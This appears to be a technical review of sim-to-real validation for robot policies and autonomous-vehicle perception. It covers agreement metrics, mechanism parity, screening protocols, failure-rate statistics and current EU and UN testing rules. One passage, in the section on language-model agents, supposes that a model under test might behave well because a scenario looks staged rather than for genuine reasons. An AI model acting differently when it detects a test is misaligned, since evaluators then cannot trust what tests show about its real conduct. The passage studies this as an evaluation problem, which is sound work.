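The second number, the *mean maximum rank violation*, measures how badly the simulator misranks policies, which matters when choosing between them. For each policy, the researcher finds the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference between its real success rate and theirs. The violation is the average of these differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies succeed on 60%, 50% and 20% of real attempts and on 70%, 80% and 30% of simulated ones. The simulator reverses the first two, whose real rates differ by 0.10,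 and places the third correctly. The violation is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or 0.067, and *r* is 0.91. Zero is a perfect score, and reversing two policies with nearly equal real success rates adds little to the violation.

By these standards, the best recent simulators do well. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automatically builds the simulated scene from a video of the real one. Over seven tasks and five types of policy, the mean correlation was 0.911 and the rank violation was 0.018. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 over 22 combinations of robot and task, with simulated scores differing from the real ones by 0.04 on average. Both teams measured only behaviour.

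The meaning of a reported correlation depends on what the simulator was compared with. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 for a simulator that generates video, but the success rates used for comparison came from LIBERO, which is also a simulator.

### What a shared score leaves out

The 0.97 in *Genie Sim Benchmark* concerns an average over the stages of a task, not the share of tasks completed. Suppose a task has two stages, reaching for the right object and picking it up. A robot that reaches correctly in all ten attempts but never picks anything up scores 0.5, and so does a robot that completes both stages in five attempts and neither in the other five. A simulator could therefore match a robot's score exactly while producing the wrong kind of failure.

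Yang and colleagues also calibrated their simulator. They recorded how real robot joints respond to commands, then adjusted properties such as friction and motor response until the simulated joints moved similarly to the real ones. Because they didn't fit these properties to the task scores, the scores are a fair check on the calibration. Over 14 combinations of robot and task, the average error fell from 0.055 to 0.044. The error shrank in eight combinations, stayed the same in five and grew in one. The correlation was already 0.95 before calibration, which left little room for improvement. Nobody examined, before or after calibration, whether the policies used the same evidence in simulation as in reality.

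Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, compared individual attempts, not only averages. The robot is a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Four learned policies and one language-model agent each attempted the same 45 layouts of household objects, once in a simulated copy of the set-up and once on the real arm. The four policies had learned from simulated demonstrations and used the same weights in both settings.

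| Policy | Simulated successes (of 45) | Real successes (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent (GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5) | 38 | 29 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 |

The five policies rank in the same order in simulation and on the real arm, so the rank violation is zero, although with five policies its 95% interval reaches 0.169. Hickok concludes that comparisons between policies carry over to the real arm but success rates do not. The comparisons carry over only as a ranking, since π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 by eleven layouts in simulation and by one on the real arm.

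The simulated and real outcomes agreed in 158 of 225 cases (70%), with agreement for individual policies ranging from 56% to 91% of the layouts. If each policy's successes had fallen on random layouts, the outcomes would still have agreed about 55% of the time. Agreement on individual cases was therefore fairly modest, even though the ranking was perfect.

Most of the disagreements were also in the same direction. The robot succeeded in simulation but failed in reality in 57 cases, and it failed in simulation but succeeded in reality in only 10. A simulated failure was therefore a better predictor of the real result than a simulated success. Of the 99 simulated failures, 89 (90%) were also real failures, but only 69 of the 126 simulated successes (55%) were also real successes.

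Hickok traces part of this to physical differences. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place, which counts as a failure. Many of the larger objects were also simulated at 0.7 to 0.9 times their true size. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation, since a policy that tries the same real layout twice may succeed only once. Each layout had only one run in simulation and one in reality, so the amount can't be measured. But ordinary variation would produce about as many disagreements in one direction as in the other.

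*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) makes the same distinction for a simulator that generates video of the robot's surroundings in response to its movements. The researchers warn that two simulators may produce similar success rates but predict success from different starting positions. If a policy succeeds on ten of twenty layouts in each world, the outcomes may agree on all twenty or on none. They ran one policy on six tasks, with twenty real attempts at each, and the simulated outcome matched the real one 81% of the time on average.

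One comparison in *GE-Sim 2.0* comes close to testing what the policy relies on. The policy uses the robot's joint angles as well as the camera images. Earlier video simulators generated only the images, and testers substituted the commanded movements for the missing angles. *GE-Sim 2.0* predicts the angles too. Without that prediction, agreement fell from 81% to 74%, and the share of real successes that the simulator reproduced fell from 82% to 67%. A simulator can therefore generate convincing images and still lose agreement because another input is wrong. The comparison measures only behaviour, since nobody checked how the policy weighted the two kinds of input.

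### The same success by another route

Agreement on individual attempts can also hide differences. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) compares one policy's performance on eight tasks in a real booth and in a simulated copy. The policy was trained only on real demonstrations. Across all tasks, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.74 for success and 0.84 for a score that includes partial progress.

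In one task, the robot puts a spoon in a bowl. It succeeded in every real episode and in 80% of the simulated ones. On the real table, it picked up the spoon on the first try, but in simulation it needed about ten tries in nearly every episode. A tester who counted only successes would miss this roughly tenfold difference.

Retrying made up for the simulator's errors in the spoon task, but not in a task where the robot places a pair of glasses on a shelf. The robot succeeded in 70% of real attempts at the glasses task and in no simulated ones. It kept trying in simulation as before, but a failed placement could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy had never learned to handle folded glasses. On the five easier tasks alone, the correlation between real and simulated success was 0.96, so a team that had chosen only tasks where retrying worked would have reported an almost perfect simulator.

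The company suspects the simulator's physics, the control of the arm or the rendering. Its evidence is video and the gripper's height over time, which show that the robot took a different route but not whether the policy used different information. The policy may have processed the view of the spoon in the same way both times until the spoon slipped.

Among these robot teams, only Sedlacek and colleagues examined a policy's internals, and they found broadly similar attention maps in simulation and reality. But they replayed a recorded movement, so the policy could not act on what it saw and a small difference in attention could not grow. They took the result as evidence that the rendered images were not too unfamiliar to the policy, which is a weaker claim than mechanism parity. Their main evidence is behavioural. Across nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts, they found a strong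 correlation in how far the robot got through each task.

### Whether the same changes cause failure

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea of contrastive evaluation to three simulators, making the same kinds of change in simulation and on a real robot. The researchers ran five policies on nine tasks, with 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. They varied the lighting and image quality, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, and the object the robot had to handle.

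They first checked whether the five policies ranked in the same order in each simulator as in reality. The average rank correlation was 0.70 for REALM, the simulator built by Sedlacek and colleagues, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. Correlations varied widely around these averages. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in exactly the right order when the wording changed, but its ranking had zero correlation with the real one when the lighting and image quality changed, so its success with one kind of change was not a good reason to trust it with another.

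For each policy, they then calculated how much each change hurt. The formula is

sensitivity = (best success − success under this change) / (best success − worst success),

where "best" and "worst" are taken over the different kinds of change. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time under altered lighting, 70% with new wording, 50% with a new layout and 40% with a new object, its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The formula removes the overall success rate and leaves the pattern. The table gives the averages over the policies.

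| Environment | Lighting and image quality | Layout | Wording | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

New objects harmed the real robot's performance most, and altered lighting had almost no effect. REALM reproduced that order, though it exaggerated the effect of wording. In VLA-Arena, a new layout did the most harm and new objects did much less, so a developer who relied on VLA-Arena would work on the wrong weakness.

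The simulator that ranked the policies most accurately also had the most realistic pattern of failures, which suggests that ranking accuracy and realistic failures are correlated. Three simulators are too few to establish this, and the real results are noisy because each policy had only five attempts for each task and kind of change.

This is a more thorough test than comparing scores, and it needs no access to the policy's internals. But its groupings are coarse, so it can miss differences in why policies fail. Two policies may get worse by the same amount in new layouts, one because it has memorised where the bowl usually stands and the other because it confuses neighbouring objects.

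*SO-101 Bench* compares why robots fail in reality and in simulation. Hickok trained one policy on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested the first in reality and the second in simulation on 906 matched tasks. Failures on the spatial tasks were sorted into three types: wrong object, bad grasp and bad placement. The mix of types was similar overall in both settings. With familiar objects, most failures were bad placements (69% in reality and 62% in simulation), and with unfamiliar ones, most were wrong objects or bad grasps.

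The match was much weaker on individual tasks. When both policies failed a task, they failed in the same way 47% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.17. The simulator doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because the policies also had different training data and the objects were in slightly different positions. Still, the result shows that two systems can have nearly the same mixture of failures while often failing differently on the same task.

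### Language-model agents

The top agent in Hickok's ranking uses a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which receives the camera images and the task rules and writes short programs that locate objects and move the arm. The agent uses Galaxea 0.5, one of the four learned policies, for grasping.

The agent's lead over Galaxea 0.5 was less certain on the real arm than in simulation. In simulation, the agent solved ten layouts that Galaxea 0.5 failed, and Galaxea 0.5 solved two that the agent failed. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. On the real arm, the counts were ten and five, and the probability was about 30%. None of the agent's 16 real failures involved the wrong object. In five of them, the agent knocked the light plastic bin, so the physical error that spoiled the learned policies' results also affected a system that plans in code.

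Freezing the model's weights is not enough to keep such an agent the same across tests, because its performance also depends on the surrounding software. On 60 simulated tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 35% of the time when it commanded the arm's movements directly, 67% when it wrote programs and 85% when it could also hand over the grasping. Real and simulated trials are comparable only if they use the same surrounding software, as they did in Hickok's study.

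Simulated and real results can also match while both tests miss the same problem. The simulator pauses while the language model computes, and the real arm holds still. The time limit counts only the time spent moving. A typical real attempt lasted 197 seconds with the agent and 38 with Galaxea 0.5 alone. In X Square Robot's tests of GPT-6 Astra, another language model, each decision took more than 30 seconds while the simulated world stood still. Neither result shows how well an agent would perform if the objects kept moving while it computed.

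These are measurements of behaviour. If an agent writes programs, a tester can also read the program, which she can't do with a steering network. If the program computes the arm's target from the position of the toy truck in one world and from the edge of the table in the other, she can see the difference in the code. But the code doesn't show why the model chose that target, so she still needs evidence about how the model made the choice.

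Developers also test language models without a robot, using written scenarios such as an invented company's mailbox with a tempting file in it. Unlike paired images, these scenarios can include real conversations copied verbatim, which leave no gap between the test input and the real one. A gap arises only where the tester invents something, such as a colleague's name or a password left in view. These inventions usually have no real counterpart for comparison, because nobody has recorded the crisis that the scenario describes.

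A language model might also base its decisions on signs that a scenario is made up. Suppose it declines to misuse the password both in the test and in a real office. It may decline in the office because the password belongs to somebody else, and in the test because the situation looks staged. Its actions match but depend on different evidence, as with the steering network that followed a bright band in the sky. If the tester then makes misuse more tempting in the test, the model still declines, and she learns little about how it would respond to the same temptation in the office.

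Making the scenario more realistic is a form of calibration, and the choice of target matters in the same way. A tester might rewrite the invented mailbox until the model's output no longer mentions being tested. That matches only one output, and signs of a test might still affect the model's actions without being mentioned. The tester could check for this by changing one suspicious detail at a time and seeing whether the model's action changes, or by comparing the model's internal activity on the invented mailbox and on a real one.

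## Using simulated results in a safety argument

An assessor decides whether a developer's evidence is good enough to let a car onto public roads. Suppose the developer reports that the car's camera system passed 10,000 simulated tests with worn lane markings. To conclude from this that the car is safe where markings are worn, the assessor has to accept four statements, each of which can be false even if the ones before it are true.

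| Statement | Support from output agreement | Support from mechanism parity |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated result: the system passed the tests as run | None (logs and repeat runs settle this) | None |
| Simulator credibility: on recorded scenes, the system behaves the same on synthetic and real images | Direct, for scenes like the tested pairs | Some, because a coincidental match becomes less likely |
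| Transfer to the road: the system would also pass with real worn markings | Little | Some, if it relies on the markings to a similar degree in both worlds |
| Safety claim: the remaining risk is low enough | None directly | None directly |

Mechanism parity is most useful for judging whether results will transfer, where output agreement is the weakest evidence. Even there it isn't proof, because a system that relies on road markings in both the real and simulated versions of an ordinary scene may switch to another cue when the tester fades the markings. To support the safety claim, the assessor also needs to know how often the car will encounter worn markings, how serious its errors would be, and whether its other sensors would correct them.

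### The screening procedure

Two of the 2026 Warwick papers describe how a tester could use the evidence measures in practice. *C-DFF* contains a five-step protocol, and *Mechanism Parity* puts the ordinary image and output checks in front of it. Together, they give this procedure:

1. Pair the images, and flag any pair whose viewpoint, timing or objects don't match closely.
2. Compare the images and the outputs. A pair that fails here already has a visible problem.
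3. For the remaining pairs, compute the decisive-feature distance (DFF) and the concept distance (C-DFF), and compare them with thresholds.
4. Send pairs with matching outputs but large distances to a human reviewer, along with a list of the concepts that gained or lost importance.
5. Adjust whatever part of the generator draws those concepts, then run all the checks again.

Safaei and colleagues also suggest a permanent alarm that would go off if the shift in a critical concept, such as road, lane or sidewalk, left its usual range after a simulator update. Their 19 concepts don't include lane markings, which count as part of the road. A tester interested in worn markings would need a labelling network that separates paint from asphalt.

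Safaei and colleagues want the evaluator to record, for every scene, where the pair came from, the versions of the generator and the system under test, the settings of the search and the labelling network, and all the scores. This is sensible because their own distances changed by factors of thousands when they changed the search.

The searches take little computing time. Testing ten generators on the 96 benchmark pairs took 50 minutes. A developer with one generator needs only 576 searches, which would take about ten minutes. Using all 2,126 KITTI pairs would take about three and a half hours.

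Human review takes longer. The benchmark's disagreement rule picked out 426 cases, or about 43 per generator. At ten minutes each, reviewing one generator's cases would take about seven hours. The developer also has to record real scenes and build synthetic versions of them, which probably takes far more work than either.

### Why the rule is one-sided

Safaei and colleagues propose using the results conservatively. A mismatch can be a reason to exclude a piece of simulated evidence or review it sooner, or it can help explain an odd result. A pass reduces one kind of doubt about the simulator but is not evidence that the car is safe.

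The asymmetry also makes sense statistically. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs have a real mismatch, and the screen flags half of those and a tenth of the other 80. It then flags 18 pairs, 10 of which have a real mismatch, and passes 82, 10 of which also have one. A flag therefore raises the chance of a mismatch from 20% to 56%, while a pass lowers it only to 12%. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured how many real mismatches the screen catches, but any screen that misses half of them will give weak reassurance.

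In this example, 8 of the 18 flagged pairs have nothing wrong with them, so the developer should review each flagged pair before rejecting it. If she threw out every flagged pair automatically, she would lose usable evidence. She might also make her simulator look better than it is by reporting results only for the remaining pairs.

### Thresholds and pass rates

The screen needs a threshold, which both papers set using percentiles. In *C-DFF*, Safaei and colleagues computed the concept distance for the pairs from three of the KITTI drives and took the 90th and 95th percentiles as thresholds. They then counted how many pairs from the other two drives had distances at or below those thresholds.

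For drivable area, 97% of the pairs passed at the 90th-percentile threshold and all passed at the 95th. For steering and lane lines, slightly under 90% passed at the 90th. The 97% pass rate means that the drivable-area distances were smaller on the two held-out drives than on the three used to set the threshold, not that 97% of the pairs have acceptable evidence.

A threshold set at the 90th percentile can't certify anything by itself, because 90% of the pairs used to set it will pass however bad the generator is. If every distance were ten times larger, the threshold would be too, and the same pairs would pass. Safaei and colleagues therefore call their thresholds operational summaries, not safety guarantees.

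*Mechanism Parity* shows how much the choice of percentile matters. The output-guided steering generator passed the steering screen on 59 of its 96 pairs (61.5%) at the 75th percentile and on 88 (91.7%) at the 95th. The additional 29 pairs passed although neither the images nor the driving system had changed. This is also one of the three generators whose images the paper classes as visual failures, yet an assessor who saw only the 91.7% might well have approved it.

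The pass rate of the concept-guided lane-line generator, whose images look much better, rose from 86.5% to 99.0% on the same screen. Safaei and colleagues suggest that a stable pass rate strengthens the case for a generator and that a large change should prompt a manual review. This check is useful, but pass rates necessarily rise with the threshold, and a rate that starts near 100% can't rise much. A stable rate mostly indicates that few of the generator's distances lie between the two thresholds.

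A threshold is meaningful only if the tester connects it to something she cares about. She could fade the lane markings in both members of several hundred pairs and measure how differently the system responds to the two. If the responses nearly always agree for pairs below a certain distance, that distance is a defensible limit for tests of worn markings. Nobody has published such a calibration for these measures.

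### Comparing failure rates

An assessor may want a failure rate instead of a verdict on each pair. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), which shares two of its five authors with the Warwick work, proposes a measure for this called *risk estimation fidelity*. It starts from the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet on the road. "Failure" can mean a crash, a near-miss or any other event the assessor chooses.

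Let θ̂r be the estimate of this probability from real tests and θ̂s the estimate from simulated ones. The simulator meets the standard for a tolerance ε and an error level α if

Pr(|θ̂s − θ̂r| < ε) > 1 − α.

With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05, for example, the developer must be at least 95% confident that the two estimates lie within two percentage points of each other. The gap between them has three parts:

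θ̂s − θ̂r = (θ̂s − θs) + (θs − θr) + (θr − θ̂r),

where θs and θr are the true failure probabilities in simulation and on the road. The first and last parts are sampling error, which shrinks as the developer runs more tests. The middle part is the simulator's bias, and only a better simulator can reduce it.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The developer then simulates comparable scenarios.

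| Stage | Simulated near-misses | Simulated rate | Probability of a gap within two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 45 of 2,000 | 2.25% | 0.83 |
| Original simulator, more runs | 102 of 4,000 | 2.55% | 0.91 |
| Improved simulator | 58 of 2,000 | 2.90% | 0.95 |

To get the first probability, they treat the gap as normally distributed around the observed difference of −0.0115. Its standard error combines the variance of both estimates:

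√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088.

About 83% of that distribution lies between −0.02 and +0.02, so the simulator fails. The improved one passes by a hair.

The 500 real scenarios contribute 86% of the variance in the first row, so more simulation barely reduces the total. In the second row, the probability rises mainly because the new sample happened to have a higher failure rate. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only from 0.83 to 0.84.

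The same limit applies after the simulator passes. In the example, the developer then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0%. The interval is narrow, but it describes the simulator. An assessor who adds the permitted gap of two percentage points gets an upper limit of about 5.0% for the road. The 500 real scenarios alone give the same upper limit, so the simulation adds almost no information about how high the real failure rate might be.

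A tolerance of two points is also generous when the rate is 3.4%, and Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more in real safety cases. Rare failures are even harder to check, because if a car fails in one scenario out of 10,000, a sample of 500 real scenarios will contain no failures about 95% of the time. A simulator that never produces a failure would then match the real data perfectly. To address this, Zhao and colleagues suggest combining the test results with other evidence about the simulator, such as the quality of its physical models, but they leave the method for future work.

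### Equal rates, different failures

Zhao and colleagues warn that two close estimates may come from very different failures, so they don't want their measure to replace comparisons of individual scenes. Suppose a car drives half its scenarios by day and half by night. On the road it fails in 0.8% of the daytime scenarios and 6% of the night ones. In the simulator the two figures are swapped. The overall rate is 3.4% in both, so comparing only the overall rates would not reveal the difference.

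The operator then moves the car to a delivery service that does 80% of its driving at night. The real failure rate rises to 5.0%, while the simulated rate falls to 1.8%. The developer may also have spent the months before the move fixing daytime failures that occurred only in the simulator.

Comparing rates separately for day and night would expose this error. But the developer has to choose the categories, and differences within a category can still cancel out. Matching outputs are enough to estimate a failure rate in situations like those sampled, but if simulated and real failures have different causes, a repair that works in simulation may not prevent failures on the road.

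### What current rules require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. Part 4 of Annex III covers the credibility of virtual testing. The manufacturer must document in a "simulation handbook" what its simulation tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether the code is correct, who is competent to use them, and whether they suit the intended tests. The approval authority can check the results with physical tests.

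The manufacturer must choose measures for comparing simulation with reality and justify how much difference it tolerates. The regulation's examples all describe behaviour: detection rates, positions, speeds, accelerations, time to collision and the moment of braking. The list is not exhaustive, so a manufacturer could add decisive-feature distance, but Part 4 does not require evidence about which parts of a scene the driving system relied on.

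Part 4 requires a sensitivity analysis, in which the manufacturer changes the simulator's parameters slightly and identifies those with the most effect on the simulated results. This could show that the simulated results depend heavily on the brightness of the sky, but not whether results on real images depend on it to the same degree.

Part 4 treats calibration similarly, defining it as adjusting a model's parameters to improve agreement with a reference and requiring the manufacturer to use and document a robust procedure. A generator tuned until the steering angles match could satisfy this requirement even if the steering network responds to an artefact.

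Two other requirements are more relevant to this problem. The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the tools to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". This is the transfer statement from the chain, and an assessor could reasonably ask for evidence of mechanism parity to support it, although Part 4 doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty from its modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different modelling approaches where possible, and add safety margins that reflect that uncertainty. Running the same test on several generators that match the system's outputs equally well, as Beven's work on river models suggests, would suit this requirement.

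After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on how the vehicles perform in service and show that this is consistent with the earlier assessment. This does check the simulated results, but only after the cars are on the road. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules, mainly to allow automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, but left Part 4 unchanged.

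On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the two texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Regulation No. 185 is still formally a draft. According to a United Nations (2026) notice, the Secretary-General received its text on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless member countries block it within six months.

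GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global regulation, which requires manufacturers to test virtually, on a track and on real roads. They must also present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, and keep monitoring the vehicle after launch. An amendment proposed in June, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Draft guidance for applying the rules also covers simulation credibility. None of these summaries mentions evidence about a driving system's internal mechanism, though a summary could omit this detail.

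France reported on a May 2026 workshop about virtual testing for vehicle rules in general. *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the matters still to be agreed. Regulators who haven't agreed on the size of a safety margin are unlikely to set a limit on decisive-feature distance soon.

Industry standards address related questions. ISO 34502 gives a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 describes how to build a safety case for an autonomous product. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a wet road. A steering network that follows a band in the sky has no broken part, so the problem seems to fit best under ISO 21448. Safaei and colleagues suggest that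 their measures might fit into ISO 21448 and UL 4600, but they leave the integration for future work and don't claim that either standard already requires mechanism parity.

### Are the maps good enough for assurance?

For two of the three systems, two ways of making explanation maps barely agree on which pairs have the larger distances. A sceptical assessor may therefore object that the maps are too unreliable to use at all in a safety case. The one-sided rule partly answers this objection. If the developer never counts a pass as proof of safety, a bad map can't create a false proof, and a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time.

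But if the flags are close to random, the reviewer is examining a random sample of pairs, which she could have picked without any maps. A pass may also reassure people more than the rule permits, especially once it is recorded in a spreadsheet as just a pass. The objection therefore largely succeeds for steering and lane lines. A developer could use the screen for those outputs to find cases to examine, but shouldn't report the pass rate as evidence. The drivable-area screen is more suitable for use in the argument, provided that a reviewer confirms the flagged mismatches by altering the images and observing the outputs.

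### Would real tests be a better use of the money?

Real tests don't depend on a generator, so a safety argument based on them doesn't have to show that simulated results transfer to the real system. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of testing methods shows why developers still want simulation. Suppose a car has a single fault that causes a failure in one of every 1,000 scenarios. The chance of missing the fault in 1,000 random real scenarios is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If simulated tests concentrate on difficult situations and 1% of them trigger the fault, the chance of missing it in 1,000 tests is about 0.004%.

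That advantage disappears if the synthetic images give the system a cue that real roads lack. The fault may then never appear in simulation, even in a million tests. So a developer who depends on simulation has good reason to spend some of her budget checking what the system relies on. The check takes ten minutes of computing, which is trivial compared with a week of track time, at least for a developer who already has the pairs.

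A developer who has no recordings of real scenes must make some before she can screen anything, and those recordings are themselves real test data. This makes the choice between screening and testing on the road closer. Safaei and colleagues present the screen as a way to direct limited real tests to the scenes where the simulator is in doubt. That is plausible, but they haven't compared it with choosing the scenes at random or asking an experienced test driver to choose them. A small developer with one car and a short route may do better to skip the screen and drive the route.

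### Scenes with no real twin

The hardest objection to answer is that a stress test usually has no real twin. Screening ordinary pairs doesn't solve this problem.

A tester can sometimes compare the altered condition with real examples of it, even if she has no real recording of the same scene. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for artificial rain from sprinklers at a test site. They compared the sizes and speeds of the drops with those in about 10,000 samples of real rain, and a laser scanner's response to the artificial rain with 728 recordings made in real rain.

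Such checks can expose large errors. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from a German test facility where a setting of 50 millimetres an hour produced only about 31. A developer who relied on the setting would have thought her car could handle much heavier rain than it had been tested in. However, these comparisons covered the rain and the sensor's response, not the evidence that a driving system used. A system could still respond to something particular to the artificial rain, such as the way the drops catch the site's lighting.

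The tester can check worn markings more directly by covering or scraping the paint on a closed track, photographing it, and building synthetic copies of a few dozen of those scenes. She then has real photographs to compare with a sample of the altered scenes. She still has to extrapolate to the other altered scenes, but they differ much less from this sample than from scenes with fresh paint.

### A decision on 100 paired scenes

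Suppose a developer wants to test in simulation how a drivable-area system copes with faded road edges. An assessor gets 100 paired scenes that weren't used to tune the generator. Before looking at them, she sets the threshold for each of the two evidence distances at its 90th percentile across 200 other pairs, and requires the two road masks to overlap by at least 90%.

Eight of the 100 pairs are badly matched, with parked cars in different places, so she draws no conclusion from them. Another 12 fail the image or output checks. Of the remaining 80, 14 (17.5%) exceed at least one evidence threshold. That number alone is not unusual, because two 90th-percentile thresholds would flag between 10% and 20% of pairs like those used to set them.

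She then has a reviewer fade the road edge in both images in each of the 14 flagged pairs and compare how the masks change. Five flags come from labelling errors or small pairing errors that the first check missed. In three more pairs, the evidence maps differ but the masks change in almost the same way. The last six show a real problem, because the generator draws a hard shadow along the verge, and the system follows that shadow in the synthetic image but follows the kerb in the real one. All six are on tree-lined streets, which account for 18 of the 80 pairs.

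The screen may also have missed some mismatches. On the other streets, 54 pairs passed, and the assessor has the reviewer repeat the fading test on 20 of them, chosen at random. The responses agree in all 20, so the assessor can be 95% confident that at most six of the 54 have a mismatch that this test would reveal.

| Scenes | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Badly matched pairs | Pair again; no conclusion |
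| 12 | Images or outputs differ | Return to the simulation team |
| 18 | Tree-lined streets, six with a confirmed mismatch | Reject simulated edge tests here; use real ones |
| 5 | Labelling or pairing errors found in review | Correct and repeat |
| 57 | Other streets, no important mismatch found | Accept as supporting evidence |

She rejects all 18 tree-lined scenes because the mismatches have a common cause, which the screen may have missed in some of the 12 that passed. For the other streets, she lets the developer cite simulated tests of faded edges if tests on a closed track with worn edges give similar results for a sample of the scenes. She requires the track tests because a reviewer edited the photographs on a computer, and the system may have responded to traces of the editing.

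The developer cannot extend the result to rain or darkness, because all the pairs show dry roads by day. She also cannot quote it as a failure rate for the car, because the scenes were not a random sample of its driving and no car was moving. If she fixes the generator's shadows, she has to repeat the whole screen on fresh pairs, including the streets that were acceptable before, because the new version may have introduced a different artefact there.
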